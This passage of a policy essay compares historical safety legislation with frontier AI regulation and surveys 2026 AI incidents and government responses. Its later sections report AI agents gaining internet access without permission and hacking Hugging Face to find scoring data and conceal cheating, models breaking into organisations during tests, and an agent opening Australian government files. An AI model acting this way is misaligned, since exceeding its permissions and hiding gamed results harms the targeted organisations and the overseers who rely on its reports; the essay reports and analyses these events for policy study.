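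Henninger objects in *Drug Lag* that the existing safety rules had already allowed the FDA to catch thalidomide. He is right that they kept it off the market, and proof that a sedative works would not have revealed that it harms a fetus. But the manufacturer had given the drug to about 20,000 Americans in trials, and seventeen of the pregnant women among them later reported deformed infants. The 1962 amendments tightened the rules for such trials and ended a system under which a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within sixty days. Part of the law therefore responded to the disaster, but its most expensive requirement, proof that a drug works, came from an older complaint about useless drugs.

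### Collisions between aircraft

American aviation had federal rules early. The aviation industry did much to bring about the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because its leaders thought few people would fly until the government licensed pilots and aircraft. By the 1950s two federal bodies shared responsibility for civil flying, while the armed forces controlled much of their own traffic in the same airspace.

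In 1949 a fighter plane struck an airliner approaching Washington, and 55 people died. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Both planes were in airspace where controllers did not keep aircraft apart, and each crew had to look out for other traffic.

Several months before the Grand Canyon collision, President Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis to plan better air traffic control. In 1957 Curtis recommended a single independent agency, and Congress set up a temporary board to modernise the system. Two more collisions, both between airliners and military jets, killed about 60 people in the spring of 1958. Supporters introduced a bill for the new agency the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed it in August.

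The Federal Aviation Act gave one agency control over the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. The act did not end collisions at once. In 1960, two airliners collided over New York, killing 134 people. Radar coverage also improved during these years, so the agency was not the only cause of the later fall in collisions.

### Cigarettes and evidence that companies kept back

Smoking kills slowly, and no single disaster forced Congress to act. Strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in 1950. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, and a federal law required a one-line warning on cigarette packs from 1966. Congress did not give the FDA general authority over tobacco products until 2009.

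*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, uses tobacco as one of its main historical cases. The report recounts how tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. They also lobbied for a single-line federal warning and against stronger ones, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The weak federal rule then displaced stronger action by the states. The delay eventually proved expensive for the companies, which owed an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years of a 1998 settlement with state attorneys general.

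The report gives a similar account of energy companies. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's own researchers later forecast warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments need independent checks on what companies know. They add that governments can act on good forecasts before observing harm, just as people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. This position is notable because Bommasani, a lead writer of the report, called in 2024 for strong evidence first.

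The tobacco case supports disclosure more strongly than it supports any particular limit on a product. By 1964 the government had reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and Congress still required only a weak warning. Better information earlier would have deprived the companies of an excuse but left their influence intact.

The report's remaining major case is the internet, whose early protocols were designed for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that spread out of his control and infected 5 to 10% of connected machines within a day. He was convicted, but the weaknesses remained and were very hard to remove by the time the network had become commercial, which is another example of the Collingridge dilemma. However, the report does not show which law would have produced a secure internet, or how much of the network's growth such a law would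 have prevented.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power came under government control before a civil industry existed, the reverse of the usual order. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government a monopoly, largely because the technology came out of a weapons programme. A 1954 act let private companies build and run reactors under licence. Early control did not guarantee independent oversight, since the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and policed the industry until Congress split those jobs in 1974.

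On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died immediately and little radiation escaped, but around 140,000 people left the area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination, reports that these changes improved safety but raised costs, and that the United States approved no new commercial reactors until 2012.

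This history is a fair warning to supporters of early AI rules, but regulation was only one cause of the decline. Utilities had begun cancelling reactors before the accident because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction had become very expensive. Even so, the case shows how long an overcautious system can last. In 2024, forty-five years after Three Mile Island, Congress told the commission to revise its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

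### Early rules that worked, and one that soon failed

Scientists can also pause without a law. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. Researchers met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines that were binding on the laboratories it funded.

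Congress debated bills on the subject over the next two years but passed none. As experiments went on without known harm, the institutes relaxed the guidelines, which they could do without asking Congress. Nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident. Its burden was relatively small, though, because it was short and most of the researchers depended on one source of money.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the home-taping law that Winter and Bullock cite, was less successful. Record companies feared that digital recorders would let people make endless perfect copies. The act made manufacturers pay a royalty on each recorder and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. Its definitions largely left out ordinary computers, and within a few years people were copying music on those instead. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a portable MP3 player also fell outside the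 act.

The 1992 act failed because Congress based its requirements on a particular kind of machine. The 1852 steamboat act also set technical details, including the thickness of the iron, but the basic design of the western steamboat engine had settled by the end of the 1830s. Detailed rules written early are safest when the technology has stopped changing or an agency can revise them.

### How long the delays were

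The length of a delay depends heavily on the starting point, so the table gives it both from the first serious harm and from the disaster that people usually connect with the law. A law counts as effective if it gave officials real power over the harm.

| Case | First serious harm | Disaster linked with the law | Effective law | Years from first harm | Years from disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
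| Steamboat boilers | 1816 | Explosions of 1851–52 | 1852 | 36 | Under 1 |
| Unsafe medicines | By 1906 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 1938 | At least 32 | Under 1 |
| Useless medicines | By 1912 | Thalidomide, known by 1961 | 1962 | At least 50 | 1 |
| Mid-air collisions | 1949 | Grand Canyon, 1956 | 1958 | 9 | 2 |
| Cigarettes | 1950, first strong evidence | None | 2009 | 59 | None |
| Civil nuclear power | None before the law | None | 1946 | Law came first | None |
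| Recombinant DNA | None known | None | 1976, guidelines only | Rules came first | None |

Some of these dates are debatable. The delay for steamboats would be 22 years if the 1838 act counted as effective, and the delay for cigarettes would be 16 years if the 1966 label did. For medicines, the starting dates are the years in which Congress had clearly recognised the problem. Most reasonable changes to the dates would not remove the contrast between the last two columns. Legislatures that acted after a disaster did so within about two years, but they had usually known about the danger for much longer.

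### Whether the disasters caused the laws

A sudden harm, which political scientists call a focusing event, came shortly before each of the steamboat, medicine and aviation laws. The FDA notes that the 1938 act was neither the first nor the last health bill to pass only after a disaster. But much of the preparation for these laws was already complete when the disasters came.

| Law | Bill or plan already drafted | Agency already in place | Industry position |
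|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | Yes; the Senate had passed a bill | No | Little sign of support |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Years of proposals to mend the 1838 act | Local inspectors only | Western owners wanted publicly paid inspections; eastern owners tended to object |
| Medicines, 1938 | Yes, since 1933 | FDA | Hostile at first, later divided |
| Medicines, 1962 | Yes, Kefauver's bill | FDA | Opposed to much of the bill |
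| Aviation, 1958 | Yes, Curtis's plan of 1957 | Two civil aviation bodies | Airlines broadly in favor |
| Cigarette labels, 1965 | Yes, a stronger federal rule proposed in 1964 | Federal Trade Commission | Preferred one weak national label |

In every case in the table, someone had already worked out a proposal before the disaster. A disaster therefore seems to affect the timing of a law more than its content. Kefauver's bill is the clearest example. It came out of an old campaign against useless and overpriced drugs, but it passed because of a scandal about a dangerous drug.

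The 1938 act fits this account less neatly. Ballentine writes that Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937 and that the deaths hastened the result. But she also says that lawmakers added the section on new drugs to prevent another such tragedy, and FDA's *Part II* says that the outcry reshaped the drug provisions. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) leaves open whether the act would have passed without public support. So Congress could act quickly because a bill was already waiting, and the disaster led it to strengthen that bill.

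A disaster and a drafted bill together do not guarantee regulation. Congress had both in 1832, two years after the steamboat Helen McGregor exploded, and the bill failed. By 1852 many western steamboat owners wanted a better inspection system, and they got concessions in return. The government took over the cost of inspection, and the new act dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

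Companies that want uniform rules can make a law easier to pass without making it stronger. Food manufacturers sought a federal standard for weights and measures in 1913 because of the growing variety of state laws. Buyers also benefited, from clearer labels. Cigarette makers accepted a national warning that kept stronger state warnings off the pack.

International agreements show the value of an existing agency even more clearly. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments negotiated two binding conventions within five months. The Option Space gives much of the credit to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had technical experts, people who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. The 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer also benefited from earlier preparation. Scientists had suggested the danger in 1974, and by the time they found the hole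 over Antarctica in 1985, a United Nations body had laid the groundwork for negotiations and DuPont had substitutes it expected to sell at a profit in place of the harmful chemicals.

### Disasters that changed little

A list of famous safety laws makes disasters seem more likely to lead to legislation than they are. Dangerous industries have so many disasters that nearly every safety law follows one. Langlois and colleagues' rates imply about 240 boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1825 and 1852, and Congress passed two important safety acts in that time. At least 75 of the explosions happened before 1838 and led to inquiries and failed bills, but no safety statute.

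Larger disasters have also brought slow or weak responses. The Sultana exploded in 1865 with more than 2,400 people aboard, and perhaps 1,800 of them died. Congress did not reorganise steamboat inspection until 1871. When the Eastland rolled over in Chicago in 1915, killing 812, legislators soon introduced a bill, but Voulgaris reports that it took nearly twenty years to pass. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, yet governments agreed only to a non-binding action plan. The Ebola outbreak of 2014 led to calls for better international preparation but no new binding agreement.

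Cases in which restraint was wise are even harder to find, because historians write about products that did harm more often than about feared products that proved harmless and were never regulated. The California report's choice of cases has this weakness. Bommasani and colleagues say they looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and in all three of their main examples the delay did harm. They also briefly describe pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as successes. They include no rule that, like the 1992 recording act, came too early or aimed at the wrong thing.

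The seat-belt case still shows that a legislature can wait far too long if it waits for most people to agree. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. As late as 1984, 65% of Americans in one poll opposed laws requiring people to wear them. The report cites a government estimate that belts have since saved over 8,900 lives a year.

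These histories therefore show that long delays happen and that a prepared bill can pass quickly after a disaster. But nobody has drawn the cases from a full list of dangerous technologies, so we can't use them to estimate how often a disaster leads to a law or how often early regulation is a mistake.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Frontier AI has already departed from the usual order, because the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all passed their laws before any AI accident on the scale of the Moselle disaster. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had some of the effect of a disaster, since it made the technology's abilities obvious to people who had paid no attention to it. The Option Space links the release to amendments to the EU AI Act and to the creation of government AI safety institutes. Even here, a bill already existed, because the European Commission had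 proposed the act in April 2021.

The speed of change is a more serious difference. Steamboat inspectors in 1852 could measure a boiler against a standard design that had changed little in more than a decade. Frontier developers change their models and methods within months. Today's systems would be long obsolete after a thirty-year delay, so lawmakers can't count on having the time that Congress had with boilers. But the same speed makes a detailed early rule more likely to become outdated, as the recording act did. Both problems strengthen Winter and Bullock's case for letting an agency update technical definitions, as Congress eventually did for aircraft.

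The FDA needed almost all its field staff to trace one medicine through salesmen, druggists and doctors, some of whom kept no proper records. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so its closest precedents in this respect are nuclear power and recombinant DNA. In those fields, a government controlled the licences or the funding and could act before a disaster. The comparison is weaker once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

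Irreversible harm is the strongest reason not to be reassured by the cases in which late laws worked. Boiler explosions killed tens or hundreds of people at a time, so when Congress finally passed an effective law, most of the people it could protect were still alive. In the two-period example, late action could still avert a large share of the loss. Inspectors could find and take back bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide, but nobody could do the same with copies of a dangerous model. If the first serious AI accident were itself a catastrophe, a law passed eight months later would come too late for most of its victims.

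People also can't easily avoid the risk. A cautious traveller could refuse to board a steamboat, and a smoker can stop, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once these systems are in wide use. Someone who never uses a chatbot could still lose power or medical care in an AI-assisted cyberattack. The risk to such people is a reason for public rules even where users accept the danger, although it does not show how likely that danger is.

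## Judging whether an incident will lead to a law

In the historical cases, Congress acted quickly after a disaster when someone had already worked out a proposal. Political scientists have studied why, and their work suggests what to look for after an AI incident. An early test came in 2026, when AI agents broke into several organisations' computers and the American and Australian governments responded publicly.

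### When problem, proposal and politics meet

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy. He found that three things develop largely independently: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals, often for years, and elections and public opinion change the politics. A law becomes likely when all three are favorable at once, which Kingdon called a policy window. Someone still has to connect the three, as Kefauver did in 1962 when he used thalidomide to revive his drug bill.

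A crisis or an election can create an opportunity to pass a law, but the opportunity is lost if nobody has a proposal ready. It usually ends soon, because people feel they have dealt with the problem, give up after a failed attempt or turn to other news.

In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that is either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public learns of the event at the same time as policymakers. Birkland found that much of the event's effect on policy depends on organised groups, some of which use it to press for change while others try to contain it, for instance by calling it a freak accident. Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and it passed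 the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

Together, the two accounts suggest asking four things after an AI incident:

- Can people outside the field see the harm, and did it come suddenly?
- Do the company, the government and independent investigators agree on the cause?
- Has someone already drafted a bill that deals with that cause?
- Who is mobilised on each side, and can supporters get a vote before attention fades?

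None of these questions measures how dangerous the technology is. A near miss that hurts nobody could reveal a serious danger and still fail the first question, while a visible but minor accident could lead to a law.

### The dispute over AI warning shots

People who worry about AI catastrophe call an incident a "warning shot" if it falls short of catastrophe but could persuade people to act against a larger danger. Many of them expect a warning shot to lead to strong rules. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its writer's long-held assumption that politicians and the public would act forcefully against AI companies once the danger became real. The writer thinks the attack on Hugging Face that July might be the shock society needs, but finds that most of society still isn't recognizing the danger.

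In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares advise against counting on an incident to lead to a law. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to frontier development. Their main evidence is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts had warned about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists still dispute whether a leak caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few researchers do this work and its benefits have been negligible. As of August 2025, such research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, though the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

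The COVID-19 pandemic is better evidence that a disputed cause weakens the response to a disaster than that governments ignore warnings in general. Governments couldn't restrict a small field of laboratory research with little money behind it after millions of deaths, so they seem unlikely to restrict one of the world's richest industries after a lesser shock. But this is a single case, and people who thought the virus had come from an animal market had no reason to see the pandemic as an argument against laboratory research. Governments have also reacted strongly to other shocks, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

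An AI company might not be able to settle such a dispute even if it wanted to. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could work out the probable cause and rebuild the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can do this with an AI model, because developers train models without understanding how they work inside. A developer whose model misbehaves trains it further until the behavior becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect each failed escape attempt by an AI to make the next one seem less newsworthy.

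They do think a shock could produce a harsh response, and give the American invasion of Iraq as an example. Some officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government, and the 2001 attacks gave them an opportunity even though Iraq had little to do with the attacks. This fits Kingdon's account well. It is a reason for caution as well as hope, because people with a plan ready can use a crisis to pass it, whether or not the plan addresses what caused the crisis.

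Some campaigners for a pause in AI development put more weight on preparing the public. They argue that people recognise a warning only if they already have some idea what it means. Suppose an AI system killed thousands of intensive-care patients in many hospitals. The first reports might blame power cuts or faulty software, and much of the public would have lost interest before investigators found the real cause. Nobody can predict the particular accident, so these campaigners want to explain the general danger beforehand. Birkland's findings support them on the value of organised groups. The history of safety laws gives less support to the idea that the wider public must understand the danger, because most people knew little chemistry when Elixir Sulfanilamide changed the drug law.

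Other researchers have compared possible disasters by how likely each is to produce a useful response. A pandemic would be highly visible, but it might be impossible to prove that AI helped cause it, and governments might react by using more AI in medicine. An attack on power or water supplies would be easier to link to AI, but developers could argue that defenders need better AI to keep up with attackers. The researchers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that leads to adequate rules, and that governments should act without one.

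Still others think governments can be persuaded to act before a disaster, because politicians' own lives are at stake. A congressman could vote against boiler inspections with little risk to himself, but an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill him too. Politicians who believed they were in this danger would treat AI development as they treat a possible war. But the argument depends on their believing it, and in September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

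### A race in which fear changes nothing

Even without a new law, an incident might frighten developers into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't, using a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human mental work. The result rests on these assumptions:

- Two identical players are racing, and each cares only about its expected payoff. Tan has the United States and China in mind.
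- Whoever deploys AGI first takes nearly the whole prize.
- If the system turns out to be unsafe, both players suffer the same loss, whoever deployed it.
- The probability that the system is safe is the same for both, and rises with the time spent on safety research.

Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of building it, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss in a disaster and *S* the loser's share of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

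- First to deploy: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Second: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player deploys once being first is worth more than being second, which happens when *V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*]. The size of the disaster, *D*, does not affect this condition because the expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both payoffs and cancels. However, deployment is worth more than nothing only when *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*], a threshold that rises with *D*.

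If *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8 and the loser gets nothing, each player deploys as soon as AGI is worth 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if AGI is worth more than 37.5 when a disaster would cost 100, or more than 262.5 when it would cost 1,000. Between 12.5 and the threshold for a positive payoff, the players race even though each expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

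Therefore, if a warning shot only makes both players think a disaster would be worse than they had believed, it doesn't slow them down. It can even speed them up if each believes it is the more careful one. With *D* at 100, a player who believes it has a 0.8 chance of building a safe system and its rival has a 0.75 chance will deploy once AGI is worth 6.25, half the earlier threshold, to keep the rival from going first.

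Much of this follows from comparing being first with being second at the same moment. Neither player can hope that the other will also wait, so holding back never gives safety research more time. An incident could change beliefs about how likely a disaster is, as well as how bad it would be. If both players lowered *π* from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for deploying would double to 25, because the prize would be less certain. That is still far below 175, the level at which deployment would be worthwhile with *D* at 100, so the players would wait longer but not long enough.

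Tan accepts that a warning shot would help if it led regulators to change the payoffs. For example, regulators could make a developer post capital that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate, or they could guarantee the loser a share of the prize. The model is thus an argument against relying on voluntary restraint. There is now some evidence on the separate question of whether a legislature would pass such rules after an incident.

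### The incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training AI agents, which use a model to make decisions and other software to carry them out. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation said at a panel in Washington that the agents turned a tool for installing software into a message board, gained internet access without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Keith 2026, *Panel*). He said they were looking for information about how OpenAI scored their work, to keep the company from noticing that they had cheated.

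The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

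The Australian case began in June, when an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into three government websites. One held statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the agent opened private files of general Medicare data. OpenAI's own review found that the agent had not reached patient records, as Computertrends reports in *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government did not learn of the access until September.

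HeadTopics also reports that the agent broke no current law. The police had not looked into whether it did, because nobody had formally reported a crime. In the Hugging Face case, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer-access law, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit meritless but accepts that the breach was serious.

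### How governments responded

| Date in 2026 | Response | Connection with the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act | They drew it from a draft of 4 June |
| 23 July | Representatives Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu cited the Hugging Face attack |
| By 11 August | 51 House Democrats write to OpenAI and Anthropic and call for hearings | Direct response |
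| 9 September | Senator Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI | Direct response, which also drew on warnings of extinction |
| 9 September | Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler announce the Stop Rogue AI Act | They cited the Hugging Face attack |
| September | Australia's government orders a rapid review | Direct response to the Medicare access |
| 30 September | A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on rogue AI | Partly about the Hugging Face attack |
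| 12 October | An Australian parliamentary committee recommends independent safety checks | It cited the Medicare access, but parliament had set it up in August |
| 10 November | Australia's government accepts the review's 18 recommendations | Direct response |
| 19 November | Trahan outlines a rewritten FRONTIER Act | Came after the incidents and the midterm elections |

The FRONTIER Act would probably have been introduced even without the attack. It is a shorter bill taken from the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), whose draft was public more than five weeks before the attack. By 16 June, 203 state lawmakers had signed a letter opposing the larger bill's three-year freeze on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The attack may have affected when Obernolte and Trahan introduced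 the shorter bill, and it brought the bill more attention, but they had already chosen audits and transparency reports as their remedy.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems, is harder to classify. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, Lieu presented it as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and to weak safeguards on two Anthropic models. The bill is only 15 pages long, so its sponsors could have written it in the few days after the news broke, but they could equally have had it ready. Lieu and Obernolte had led a House task force on AI in 2024, so both were already working on the subject when the attack happened.

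Neither the letters from House Democrats, described in Stanciuc's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), nor Hawley's investigation would make sense without the incidents. Hawley told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted the investigation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cited recent warnings about the end of humanity to support it, as Kapko notes in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

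By then, warnings from people at Anthropic had added to the alarm over the incidents. A researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade, and on 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes lawmakers as under pressure from both the incidents and the warnings. Nobody can cleanly separate the attack's effect on Congress that month from the effect of the warnings.

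None of the American state laws on frontier developers resulted from these incidents. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted theirs before the attack on Hugging Face began, Illinois by only five days. The EU's power to fine developers took effect in August, on a date set two years earlier. The strictest rules in force or scheduled at the end of 2026 therefore came from ordinary lawmaking.

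### Why Congress did not act in 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Kingdon's account explains this fairly well. Members of Congress saw a problem and had proposals, but the politics was unfavorable. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown the next day. The House had only that week left before breaking for the midterm elections.

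The harm was also hard for most people to see. Nobody died or lost power, and the main victim was a company that few people outside the software industry use. The cause of the Hugging Face attack was much clearer than the cause of COVID-19, because OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible and METR investigated them. Even with an agreed account of what the agents did, people could still disagree about what kind of problem it was.

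Lawmakers drew different lessons from the incident. Hawley saw a faulty product and wanted companies to pay for the damage. Gottheimer and Lawler saw a security problem and wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced plans for a permanent ban on superintelligence. At the September hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more public reporting, and several senators agreed. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

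This disagreement matters because each remedy deals with a different danger. Guidelines for tracking agents might prevent another break-in without addressing a model that deceives its developer during training. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned that a disaster caused by a relatively weak AI might lead to measures against the wrong danger. Liability is broader, since it would apply to any damage a company's models cause, but courts could not award damages after a disaster that killed everyone.

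It is too early to conclude that the attack failed to produce a federal law. Little more than four months passed between OpenAI's discovery and the start of December. When past disasters led to a law, Congress sometimes took up to two years to pass it.

### Why Australia went further

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the Medicare access minor, yet it led to a larger government commitment than the attack on Hugging Face did. His government promised a new regulator that could test models and impose large penalties. It also asked officials to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from doing harm.

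Birkland's definition helps explain the difference. The harm fell on a particular community, because the websites belonged to the Australian government and held data from a health scheme that nearly every Australian uses. A foreign company was responsible, and it apologised. The companies also did little to oppose mandatory incident reporting, a central measure. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support it, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

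Much of the preparation was also complete. The inquiry had begun a month before the government disclosed the incident, and by mid-October the government had said it aimed to introduce legislation on frontier models and data centres before the end of the year (UA.News, *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*). The incident appears to have had more influence on the proposed regulator and offence, because they came out of the review it prompted.

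The commitment is weaker than some headlines suggest. The review recommended only that the government "consider" a mandatory incident-reporting system with deadlines, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them, so outsiders can't check whether they address what went wrong. UA.News expected parliament to pass the law in early 2027, but Computertrends reports that the government would only introduce it that year.

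### The position in December 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November opened a second window in the United States, this time through politics. Democrats won majorities in both houses and take control in January. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the poll combined the two subjects, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than rogue agents.

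Trahan used the change to revise her bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says she released an outline on 19 November but not the full text. Lau and colleagues relay a report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The wider reporting duty is the clearest sign that the summer's events may have changed the content of a federal bill. But the original already included some incident reporting, and a Democratic majority might have strengthened it without those events.

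A government test may also prompt action without an incident. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that within 12 hours four leading chatbots had given its testers information useful for planning terrorist attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, plans hearings in the new Congress (Tom's Guide, *US senator readies AI safety hearings*). OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT. A test like this harms nobody and investigators can repeat it, but a company can dismiss it more easily than an incident by pointing to a newer model.

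House members are also preparing for the next incident. In November, more than two dozen from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues say will assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response. If the caucus works, Congress could have a reliable account of an incident while it is still in the news. By comparison, METR's report appeared about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

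## Finding out who can block a law and who can carry it

In 2026 Congress had a drafted bill on frontier AI and an incident that alarmed many members, but it passed no law on the subject. Whether 2027 will be different depends on who can block a bill, what they fear losing, and who could win the missing votes. Some people the law would help will probably oppose it.

### Why a majority may reject a reform that would benefit it

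The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik explained this in *Resistance to Reform* (1991), using the example of trade reform. Cutting tariffs may leave most workers better off, but a worker in a protected factory can't tell whether he will find a better job or lose the one he has.

Suppose 100 software companies vote on a national safety standard. It would gain 60 of them new customers, worth 5 to each, and cost the other 40 a net 4 each. Forty of the winners already know they will gain. The remaining 60 companies know only that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, so each expects:

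(20 × 5 − 40 × 4) / 60 = −1

All 60 vote no, so the standard fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have benefited 60 companies and produced a total gain of 140. No company in the example dislikes risk or miscalculates the averages.

If a government imposed the standard anyway, the 20 unsuspecting winners would find out who they were, and a majority would then vote to keep it. Fernandez and Rodrik saw this pattern in countries such as South Korea and Chile, where authoritarian governments pushed through trade reforms that later won support. Mistakenly rejecting a reform lasts longer than mistakenly approving one, because when a reform turns out to hurt most voters, they soon vote to repeal it. Uncertainty about who will benefit therefore favors the status quo.

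A sponsor can reduce this kind of opposition by making clear who is exempt. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill covered only a handful of companies and no start-ups. State laws also help, because companies learn what a rule costs them before Congress votes on a national one. But the federal bill also met opposition that the theory doesn't explain, from people who knew exactly what they would lose and from people who objected on principle.

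### A federal bill and its price

The Great American AI Act, the June draft by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to undergo independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, it would override, or preempt, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI. Both the audits and the preemption would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

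Two software industry associations supported the draft, but Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that other industry groups opposed it. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and several consumer groups objected to its preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, began running advertisements in Trahan's home state days before the draft appeared. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, Obernolte's former partner on the House task force, said the draft couldn't serve as a basis for "productive dialogue".

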